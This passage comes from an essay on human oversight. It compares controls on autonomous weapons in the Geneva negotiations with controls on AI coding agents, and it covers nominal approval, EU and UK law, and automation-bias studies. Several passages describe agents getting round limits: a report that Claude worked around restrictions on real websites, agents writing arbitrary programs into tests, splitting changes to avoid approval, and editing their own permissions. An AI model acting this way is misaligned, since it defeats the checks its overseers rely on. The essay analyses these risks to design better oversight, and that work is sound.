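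Horowitz's rule of thumb supports this. He finds autonomous weapons easier to accept the "cleaner" the battlefield is, and expects that an autonomous tank would need more human oversight and a narrower mission because it could meet a wide variety of circumstances and targets. A commander who orders an attack on enemy vehicles in an area has made nearly every decision in advance if the area is an empty desert, but rather few if it is a town.

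This suggests, as a rough test, that an earlier decision is specific enough if the person who made it would have accepted every outcome it leaves open, had they known about it. An operator who doesn't care who is near the radar could pass too easily, so the standard has to be what someone who took the legal duties seriously would accept. Under this test, how precise an order must be depends on where it is carried out, because the same order leaves different outcomes open in different places.

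### The Geneva operating limits

In Geneva, several governments preferred setting limits in advance to supervising continuously. In another United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate argued that nobody could exercise human judgment "throughout the operation" of an air-defence weapon when threats arrive within seconds. Israel's delegate said that people could exercise judgment by designing the system, setting its operational parameters, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. The Red Cross delegate agreed that the laws of war don't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but said that they do require humans to control its effects in a specific attack.

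The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS listed measures for doing this. States should restrict:

- the types of targets
- the duration of the operation
- its geographical scope
- the number of engagements the weapon can undertake autonomously

The weapon should also be unable to change its mission parameters significantly, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A further clause limited it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

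Most of this list lasted until the final week of negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement its delegate Bonnie Docherty gave on 1 September, praised a draft paragraph that still covered scale, type of target, time, space, number of engagements, mission parameters and deactivation. The chair's suggested rewording that week left out the number of engagements, and the Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked to have it restored.

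The group adopted its report on 4 September. At a later United Nations meeting, in den Bosch said that the report requires control and human judgment and includes measures for exercising them. The clause on mission parameters was still in the text hours before adoption, when Türkiye said for the record that it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the requirement of human control but reported that the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Neither in den Bosch nor Human Rights Watch goes through the operating limits one by one, so the December list shows what states negotiated over but can't be treated as the adopted wording.

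Predictability matters for decisions made in advance because an operator who can't foresee how a weapon will behave within its limits doesn't know which outcomes those limits allow.

As the Red Cross delegate noted, the drafts also set no maximum area or time, and two of the subparagraphs required only that users *can* impose the measures. A box 20 km on a side and one 200 km on a side, which covers a hundred times the area, would both count as geographical limits. Bangladesh's delegate worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn safeguards into options, while Canada's delegate didn't regard the measures as cumulative obligations.

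States will not soon turn the limits into a treaty. The Review Conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate one. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the existing treaty's 128 member countries would keep talking until 2028.

### Targets that change after the decision

Some advance decisions stay valid for longer than others. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not. The paper contrasts these objects with a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed. The bus may be a lawful target when someone approves the attack but an ordinary bus again by the time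 the weapon reaches it. A military radar is very unlikely to become a civilian object in 40 minutes.

The ICRC makes a related argument against autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier who was fighting when the operator launched the weapon may be wounded or surrendering by the time it arrives, and attacking that soldier is then unlawful.

The loitering munition satisfies the restriction because it attacks only radars. But the restriction concerns the type of target, and the people around the target can change much faster than its type, for example if an ambulance stops beside the radar in the 34th minute.

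### Similar limits for a coding agent

Most of the Geneva limits have a counterpart among the controls a developer can place on an agent.

| Limit in the drafts | The munition without a link | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Types of targets | One type of air-defence radar | A list of allowed commands and files |
| Duration | 40 minutes | A session that ends after an hour, with passwords that expire |
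| Geographical scope | A box 20 km on a side | A closed test environment, with a copy of the shop but no real customers |
| Number of engagements | One, because it has one warhead | Caps on spending, deletions and releases |
| Changes to mission parameters | No switching to another target profile | No access to its own permission settings |
| Deactivation | Self-destruction when time runs out | A stop control that the agent can't reach |

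Physics limits how many engagements the munition can carry out. An agent can repeat an action any number of times, so somebody has to choose a cap, and it matters whether the cap applies to each action or to the total. If a shop's agent may spend up to €50 per payment with no limit on the total, it can make a hundred payments of €49 and spend €4,900 without breaking the rule.

Allowed commands are harder to compare with types of targets, because the same command can have many different effects. A munition's target profile may match the wrong object, but the munition always responds to a match by diving. "Always allow" creates a standing permission, which is given once and covers many later actions that the person giving it doesn't yet know about. Suppose the shop owner gives the agent standing permission to edit files and run the tests. Tests are programs stored in the repository, so the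 agent could write almost any program into a test and then run it. Together, these two modest permissions come close to permission to run anything.

A closed test environment handles this better than a list of commands does, because it limits where the effects can reach, whatever the agent runs. If the agent deletes every customer record in the test copy, the owner only has to make another copy.

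Standing permissions also go out of date, as the approval to attack the bus does. The owner may have let the agent clear a database table when it contained only invented customers, but six months later it may contain real ones. An expiry date makes someone review the permission. All the other controls depend on barring the agent from changing its own settings, because an agent that can edit its list of allowed commands can add to it.

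### Enforced and instructed limits

The shop owner can keep the agent away from customer records by not giving it the database password. This is an enforced limit, because the request fails whatever the model writes. The owner can also instruct the agent not to open the customer database. This is an instructed limit, which works as long as the model understands the instruction and follows it. The two may look the same to the owner for months, because a model that follows the instruction never tries to open the database.

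*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

Software can enforce only what it can recognise, such as a sum of money, a file's location or the time of day, so it can't reliably enforce a rule against making the checkout confusing for older customers. Enforced limits can also have gaps, as in the example of the tests, and an agent trying hard to finish its task may find one without anyone intending it to.

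Limits on weapons can also be enforced by software or given as instructions. Software in a munition can stop it from attacking outside its assigned area, while a commander can order the crew not to launch when refugees are on the road. The commander can question the crew about whether they followed the order, and a court can punish them if they didn't. An instruction to a model lacks this accountability, so more depends on enforcement or on how well training has taught the model to comply.

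### The argument for anticipatory oversight

Some researchers think people should oversee agents largely through decisions made in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of oversight in which the user writes a "normative agenda" before the agent acts. The agenda contains rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards the user inspects what it did, including its logs and the reasons it gave, and revises the agenda for the next round. In the causal vocabulary of Baum and Laux, this user is on the loop in an "anticipatory" way.

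Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It processes dozens of items an hour, sorting messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings and declining minor requests. If the leader had to approve each item, she would be doing much of the work she had delegated. If she only checked overall patterns now and then, she could miss a reply that revealed a student's unpublished results to a journalist. Neither kind of review would give her much control, so she has to tell the agent beforehand what is confidential and from whom.

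Baum and colleagues base the argument partly on Sheridan's account of a supervisor's work, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches the plan to the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring suffers most as automation increases, because people's attention drifts and close monitoring cancels the benefit of automating. The supervisor's useful work therefore moves to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

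A manager delegates in a similar way, by setting goals and constraints and assessing the outcome. But an employee has professional training and learns how the organisation works, and the manager can ask whether the employee understands why something matters. A user can't rely on any of this with an AI agent, so they have to explain reasons that an employee would learn on the job.

These reasons are often remote from any single action. Philosophers who write about meaningful human control say that a system *tracks* a reason if the system would behave differently were the reason different. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to every reason to brake or give way and still not track its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. Step-by-step approval mostly catches failures to respond to immediate reasons, like those for braking. The owner who approves 300 sensible-looking tool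 calls may never notice that the agent is making the checkout faster by collecting less of the information needed for refunds.

The approach also makes the user responsible. According to Baum and colleagues, the user must answer for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because the user had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This resembles Horowitz's view of the commander. This approach ensures that somebody has to explain a bad outcome, but that person may have had little control over what the agent did.

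This is a strong argument against approving every step, since reviewing all of the coding agent's calls would take longer than the work itself and would still miss slow drift. It is weaker evidence that an agenda works, because the drawbacks of one method don't show that another succeeds. Baum and colleagues say their agenda can fail at specification, translation, compliance or inspection. In the shop, the owner might forget to mention customer records, the software might turn "no deletions" into a rule that misses one command, the model might ignore an instruction, or nobody might read the log. They also present advance and reactive oversight as complements, with the agenda setting when the agent must stop and ask.

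### Limits on a range of actions

Limits set in advance determine which actions an agent can take, but not which of those it will take. The agent is permitted to take any action within the limits, including one the overseer would have refused if asked. Overseers who set limits may therefore feel in control of actions they never considered.

The munition can stay within every limit, attacking the right type of radar, inside the box, in the 35th minute, with its one warhead, and still hit a radar that stands beside a hospital. The operator never decided to make that strike and might well have refused it. Tighter limits would help. If the operator had located a radar that morning and drawn a box 1 km on a side around it, with five minutes to attack, there would probably be only one radar to find, and the operator would have come close to choosing the target. But an operator who knew that much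 would hardly need a munition that searches. People use the wide box because they don't know where the radars are.

In the closed test environment, the objection applies equally to the coding agent but matters much less. The owner hasn't chosen any of the agent's edits, and some will be bad, but almost any edit is acceptable because the owner can throw the whole copy away. The objection matters more for releases, because a rule that lets the agent release any version that passes the tests also lets it release one that passes them and charges customers twice. If the agent has to ask before each release and makes five in an hour, the owner spends two and a half minutes on approvals at half a minute each, although a release containing an hour of unseen edits may deserve longer.

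Baum and colleagues have a partial answer, because their agenda includes values as well as boundaries. A user who explains that refunds matter is trying to influence what the agent chooses within its permissions. But software can't enforce such a value, so its effect depends on the model understanding it and complying. The parts of the agenda that software can enforce mostly limit which actions the agent can take, rather than guide its choice among them.

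When decisions made in advance don't cover an action that would reach outside the test environment, the agent can ask for approval. The munition does not operate in a test environment, and its one consequential action is irreversible. It could refer an unclear case to its operator only by radio, which the enemy may be jamming.

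## Standards that separate real approval from nominal approval

An agent that stops to ask for permission gives its user control only if the user's answer depends on what the agent proposes to do. Suppose a shop owner has approved 40 software releases this month and now clicks "approve" as soon as a request appears. The 41st release charges customers twice, and the owner approves that one too. Although the rules require this approval, it is nominal because the owner would have approved any request, even one to delete all customer records.

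An owner whose approval is nominal is still in the loop under the causal definition, because the agent releases nothing until the owner clicks. That definition depends on what happens without the click, but whether an approval is nominal depends on what the owner would have done with a different request. Baum and Laux accept that such an owner is in the loop, but they hold that someone who "rubberstamps without genuine judgment" does not become an overseer by doing so.

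A nominal approval gives the owner no influence over which versions reach customers, even though that influence was the reason for requiring approval. It affects only the timing, since a release waits until morning if the owner is asleep. A timer could cause the same delay, and customers would receive exactly the same versions.

Taken literally, the definition is so strict that few people would count as approving anything. A real owner would probably notice and refuse a request to delete every customer record, yet read the message "fix discount codes" and approve a release that charges customers twice. That approval is a real check against mass deletion but only a nominal one against billing errors. A rule that relies on approval should therefore specify which mistakes the person is supposed to catch.

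A quick approval can still be real. An experienced operator may need only a second to refuse a bad request if the screen shows the right information. An unbroken run of approvals is also weak evidence of nominal approval, since an owner who receives 40 good requests should approve all 40.

Even a careful operator can give a nominal approval. Suppose the munition has a confirmation link, and the operator's screen shows a symbol on a map with the words "target matched". A radar with an ambulance parked beside it produces the same symbol as a radar standing alone, so the operator's decision won't depend on whether the ambulance is there, however long they study the screen.

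### The deleted "nominal human input" clause

Governments briefly considered including nominal approval in the definition of an autonomous weapon. In July 2024, Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the Geneva talks, circulated a draft that described such a weapon as one that can select and engage a target without further human intervention after activation. The next sentence added weapons that "require only nominal human input after activation" and so operate without suitable human involvement and judgement. The munition with the uninformative confirmation screen would probably have counted as autonomous under this clause, even though it can't attack until somebody confirms.

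In its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024*, the British organisation Article 36 supported the clause as protection against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations. If any human input kept a weapon out of the category, a manufacturer could avoid the rules by adding a button that operators always press, without giving anyone more control over the weapon.

The clause was dropped at the next session. Varella (2024) reports in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that delegates discussed four versions of the characterisation during the last week of August, and that most states seemed to find each version weaker than the last. On the Friday afternoon, Panama's delegate pointed out that the references to "nominal human input" and "human intervention" had been removed, although most delegates had supported them. Panama and Costa Rica also complained that the chair had left them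 out of his consultations. Because the group works by consensus, majority support was not enough to keep the clause.

There are reasonable arguments against the draft, whatever its opponents' motives. It didn't define "nominal", and whether an approval is nominal often depends on the crew, so the same munition might count as autonomous during a night shift but not the next morning. A lawyer who reviews a weapon before an army buys it can't know how its future operators will behave.

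The verb "require" is also a problem, because a weapon that requires a click can't also require its operator to think first. Read literally, the clause might therefore have covered every weapon with a confirmation button, including those whose operators study each target carefully. A narrower version could have been based on whether the weapon's design gives its operator enough information and time to refuse a bad target, which a reviewer can examine before any crew has used the weapon.

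The text that governments adopted in September 2026 covers weapons capable of attacking "without intervention by a human being operating the system", but it doesn't say how much thought an intervention must involve. Because the definition is based on capability, it may still cover a weapon whose confirmation step the crew can switch off. If the crew can't switch the step off, the weapon appears to fall outside the definition, even when every operator confirms by reflex. The text also requires human judgement, but that requirement is for lethal autonomous weapon systems, so it wouldn't apply to this weapon either, although the general laws of war still would.

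### Meaningful human control

Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the word "meaningful" is meant largely to exclude nominal involvement. In its comments on the 2024 draft, Article 36 wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that don't allow such control and to require it when armies use any others. Users would need a working understanding of the weapon, including what will trigger an attack, and of the place where they use it. The weapon would have to be predictable and operate within limits on duration, area and scale. Article 36 welcomed ways of deactivating a weapon but cautioned against treating them as sufficient on their own.

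Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, likewise called users' functional understanding a key component of meaningful human control. It supported draft measures on understandable interfaces, instructions and training. These measures would help the operator looking at the "target matched" screen, who may be attentive but doesn't know what the seeker has filtered out.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define meaningful human control more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They require a system to track people's relevant reasons. They also set a tracing condition, under which at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

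A nominal approval contributes nothing to tracking. The shop owner cares about refunds but would approve a release that breaks them as readily as one that doesn't, so the owner's reasons have no effect at that step. The approval doesn't help with tracing either if the owner doesn't know what the release could do. But the two conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people and machines, so an agent that reliably protected refunds by itself, built by engineers who understood its limits, might satisfy both even if the owner's approval was empty. On this theory, adding an approver is only one way to achieve control, and it is often a poor way.

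### The American preference for judgment

The United States has resisted "meaningful human control" and prefers its own phrase from Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". One American objection is that "control" suggests supervision that ordinary guided weapons lack. Crews often can't steer or recall a homing missile after launch, and no one can steer an ordinary artillery shell in flight. If control means supervising a weapon until it hits, the standard would rule out many weapons that armies have lawfully used for decades.

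The objection is fair against that reading, but not all supporters of the phrase hold it. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, both of whom have worked on autonomous weapons policy in the Pentagon, examined the matter for CNAS in *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015). Many supporters of a ban, they noted, wanted to apply meaningful human control to all weapons and expected autonomous ones to fail. Horowitz and Scharre instead studied how people use existing weapons and derived three components from this:

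- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to make sure the action is lawful
- designers have tested the weapon, and operators have the training to control its use effectively

None of these components requires a radio link to the missile. A crew that knows which aircraft it is firing at and how the seeker behaves can satisfy all three before launch. Article 36's limits on area and duration also take effect before launch. The two sides' positions on continuous supervision are closer than their slogans suggest, though they still disagree about whether weapons need new legal limits.

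The American phrase has an advantage in cases of nominal approval. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States imagined an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. That operator has plenty of mechanical control but exercises little or no judgment. Advocates of "meaningful" control would agree, and would say that the operator's control is not meaningful.

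The American phrase sets no minimum. The appropriate level varies with the circumstances, and for some weapons it may involve no human judgment after launch. The directive's categories also don't depend on how carefully operators confirm targets. A weapon whose operator must select each target counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from senior review, even if the operator doesn't look at what they are selecting. Approving targets by reflex might breach the general requirement of human judgment, but it wouldn't change the weapon's category.

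### The Geneva compromise

The Geneva drafts combined the two vocabularies in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS wrote that this "is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. Besides the operating limits, the measures it listed included a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions. An officer who confirmed every strike without looking would hardly be making that assessment.

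The phrase was convenient partly because governments could interpret it in different ways. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reported that In den Bosch later moved the phrase from the section that restates existing law to the one on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move could suggest that the phrase adds something to existing law.

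Türkiye rejected that conclusion before the report was adopted. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, its delegate said Türkiye understood that references to "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. By contrast, the ICRC had urged states in its August working paper to keep the specific measures in the same paragraph because they explain how to put judgement and control into practice.

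That disagreement affects when nominal approval counts as a failure. If the phrase only repeats existing law, a reflexive confirmation is wrong when it leads to a breach, for example because nobody verified the target. If the phrase creates a separate duty, the confirmation is itself a failure, even when the target is lawful. States have not settled which reading is right, and the November conference produced no treaty talks where they could do so. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes that outcome to opposition from the United States as well as Russia.

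### Token review under European data protection law

Civilian law has gone further than the weapons talks. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, laws that authorise the decision and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

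Having an employee click "approve" doesn't by itself take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and review has to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies an automated result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

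In the *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor credit score for her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's scoring is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when it agrees to or refuses a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank wouldn't be able to.

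By analogy, if software recommends buildings to an officer who draws strongly on the recommendation, the software's output would already count as the decision under this reasoning. The weapons definitions instead treat the officer's agreement as a human intervention, regardless of how heavily the officer relied on the recommendation.

Someone can rely heavily on a score, however, and still give real approval. A careful loan officer who checks a highly accurate score against other evidence may still follow it 99 times in 100. The officer's agreement would be real, since a wrong score would have led to a different answer, but to an outsider the figures could look much like rubber-stamping.

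Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. The company said a specialised team of employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal instead treated the deactivations as automated decisions, because Uber had not shown that the team's intervention was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

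Baum and Laux rightly argue that Article 22 is worded more weakly than the AI Act, because it concerns whether a human was present, not whether the human was effective. In practice, the guidelines and the Uber ruling have already closed much of this gap by not counting a person's presence as human involvement if it made no difference.

### The British and Californian definitions

Two newer rules include this idea in their definitions. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act allows more automated decisions than the GDPR does but requires safeguards for them, so its definition mostly determines when those safeguards apply. California's privacy regulator adopted a more detailed definition in 2025. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions,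 such as those on jobs, loans or housing, must comply with the new rules from January 2027 unless a human reviewer is sufficiently involved.

| | EU guidelines on Article 22 | British statute | Californian regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the output | The reviewer must be competent | Not specified | The reviewer must know how to interpret and use it |
| Evidence to consider | All relevant data | How far profiling produced the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
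| Power to change the result | The reviewer must have authority | Not specified | The reviewer must have authority, based on their own analysis |

The British entry on evidence differs from the other tests because it guides whoever classifies the decision, not the reviewer, on what to consider. A minister can also make regulations describing what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so the definition may become more specific.

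California's version would not count the shop owner's 41st click as real approval, if releasing software were a decision the rule covered. The owner may have the authority to refuse and may understand the request, but hasn't reviewed or analysed anything. The rule is harder to apply to someone who reads every file and still can't see the billing error, because it requires analysis but doesn't say how good the analysis has to be.

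### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the overseer's abilities more directly. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
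- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two such people must normally verify and confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks help only if each person examines the match, because adding a second nominal approval does not stop any more false matches.

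The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. They probably cover neither of the two running examples, because the Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes and repairing a checkout isn't on the high-risk list.

Article 14 mostly requires companies to make oversight possible. A hiring tool might explain its scores, warn about automation bias and have a stop button, but a recruiter who has to finish 200 applications by five o'clock might still agree with every score. The provider could have done everything the article requires. Whether the employer had met its duty to support the recruiter would depend partly on that deadline.

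### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to state what any overseer needs. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and assume that its main purpose is to reduce risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the person meets four conditions, which the table applies to the two examples.

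| Condition | Shop owner approving a release | Operator confirming a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference | Rejecting a release keeps it from customers | Refusing makes the munition break off |
| Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation | The owner can find out what customers will see and pay | The operator can see what is near the radar |
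| Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out | The owner is alert and not overwhelmed by requests | The operator is alert and has time to decide |
| Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly | The owner wants to protect customers as well as reopen the checkout | The operator wants to spare civilians as well as destroy the radar |

All four are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This makes the account widely applicable but limits its use as a legal test, since someone still has to decide how much the shop owner needs to know.

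**Causal power.** Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button. The owner's "reject" button is a pseudo-option if the agent can split the same change into smaller edits that don't need approval. A real option can still be unattractive, such as rejecting a release on the Friday before a big sale.

**Epistemic access.** An owner who doesn't understand the code could still find the double charge in a minute by making a test purchase with two discount codes in a copy of the shop. The agent's summary is less useful because the agent that wrote it missed the error. An owner who knows the release only through that summary can't form an independent view of it, and Baum and Laux warn that this kind of dependence erodes the capacity that oversight needs. Sterz and colleagues discuss having people form their own opinion before they see the system's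 output. The owner could write down what the release should change before seeing the agent's output, then compare the two.

The **self-control** condition includes being able to keep paying attention. If overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails, even though the person has a working button and good information. A split-second reaction can still count, as when someone hits the stop button just before a robot injures a worker. The shop owner may be able to handle 20 requests spread over a week, but can't handle 300 in an hour.

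**Fitting intentions.** The owner's wish for a working checkout can conflict with protecting customers. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must choose the best applicants and also check the hiring software for unfairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, though designers can't prevent people from having conflicting interests. Company rules can also give the owner's employees a reason to approve releases they doubt, for example by requiring a report for every rejection but not for approvals.

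Baum and Laux suggest two remedies for cases where the same person runs a process and oversees it. Someone else can review the overall pattern of decisions, or the system can flag where that person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. In the shop, a bookkeeper could review each week's refunds and complaints, and a separate program could compare the amounts charged before and after a release.

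An approval can fail one of the four conditions and still be real. Suppose the owner reads a release closely, sees that it hides the refund button, and approves it because refunds are expensive. The owner would have rejected a release that made refunds easier, so the approval depended on the content. The owner exercised real control, but against the customers' interests, so requiring more careful reading would not help the customers.

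Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight that fits this view. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured what participants felt, not whether they were responsible. But if Sterz and colleagues are right, an employee who could not have discovered the double charge isn't morally responsible for it, even though the log records the employee's approval of the release.

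## How automation bias weakens approval

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system over other available evidence. Following the system's wrong advice is an error of commission, as when the shop owner notices an odd total in a test purchase but approves the release because the agent reports that every test passed. Missing a problem the system doesn't flag is an error of omission, as when the owner never looks at refunds because they aren't in the agent's summary. In either case, the owner approves in name only, without meaning to give up control.

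### Bias, fatigue and justified trust

A complacent operator has stopped checking a system because it usually works, which leads mainly to errors of omission. Automation bias also affects people who do check, such as a pilot who sees that a gauge contradicts the computer and believes the computer. Fatigue can cause errors even when there is no advice to defer to, so someone who has answered 200 requests may misread the next one even if it comes from a colleague and includes no recommendation. A break might restore a tired owner's attention, but it wouldn't do much for a well-rested owner who assumes the agent knows best.

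Relying on a machine is often right. Suppose an agent judges releases correctly 99 times in 100, and the owner, working alone, does so 95 times. An owner who always defers to the agent will approve some bad releases but still make fewer mistakes than one who always follows their own judgment. Deferring becomes automation bias when the owner gives too little weight to evidence that a particular release is bad, or doesn't look for such evidence when it would be easy to get.

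An experiment on automation bias has to give participants wrong advice and evidence that would reveal the error. Ideally, it also compares participants who have an automated adviser with participants who don't. Some of the best-known experiments meet only part of this standard.

### Why people stop checking

If one in every 1,000 of the coding agent's tool calls would do serious damage, an owner who spends half a minute on each call will read for more than eight hours, on average, to reach a harmful one. The other calls are all fine, so the owner learns that checking is mostly a waste of time. A better agent makes this worse, because with one harmful call in 10,000 the same owner would read for about 83 hours. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently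 accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A large number of requests also leaves less time for each. If requests interrupt the owner every few minutes, reading each one properly leaves little time for other work. The owner starts to take shortcuts, such as reading only the first few words of a command or checking only that the tests passed. These shortcuts seem to work because nearly every request is harmless.

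The agent supplies most of the evidence. It writes the code, the tests and the summary, so if it has misunderstood how two discounts combine, all three will probably repeat the mistake. The order in which the owner sees things also matters. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own.

Refusing usually takes more work than agreeing. To reject a release, the owner has to find a reason, explain it and wait for another version, whereas approving takes one click. Fear of blame may also discourage an operator from cancelling a strike. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, so the operator might expect less criticism for letting a bad strike continue than for cancelling a good one.

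This can happen to a conscientious person because the checks get shorter without visible consequences. On a harmless request, a five-second check and a 30-second check lead to the same answer. The owner can't discover that five seconds is too short until a harmful request arrives, and perhaps not even then if the damage takes weeks to appear.

### Missed events in simulated flight

Linda Skitka tested both kinds of error with a flight simulation in the 1990s and described it in a report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what appears to be the same experiment in a journal in 1999.

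Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the gauges and map never did. Each student went through 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six.

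| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | No instructions |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed nearly two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although checking the right gauge or the map would have exposed each one. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six.

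The students with the aid still did better overall than the other group, because it helped them respond to about 11 more of the ordinary events. Relying on it was therefore a reasonable general policy. The policy failed when the aid made errors that the students were supposed to catch, and approvals exist to catch such errors. The shop owner gets the benefit of the agent's good edits without approving them.

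The students underrated the aid. On average, they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. But those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. A warning that an AI system can make mistakes, which many products now display, may therefore change what users believe about the system without changing how they use it.

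### Advice about aircraft and drone targets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the source of the recommendation as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

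Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

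These rates measure how often people changed their minds, which isn't a direct measure of bias because some of the advice was right. Participants also did barely better than guessing in practice rounds without a time limit, identifying an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five. People who find the task that hard have good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants were reminded that their mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The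 robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its advice was random.

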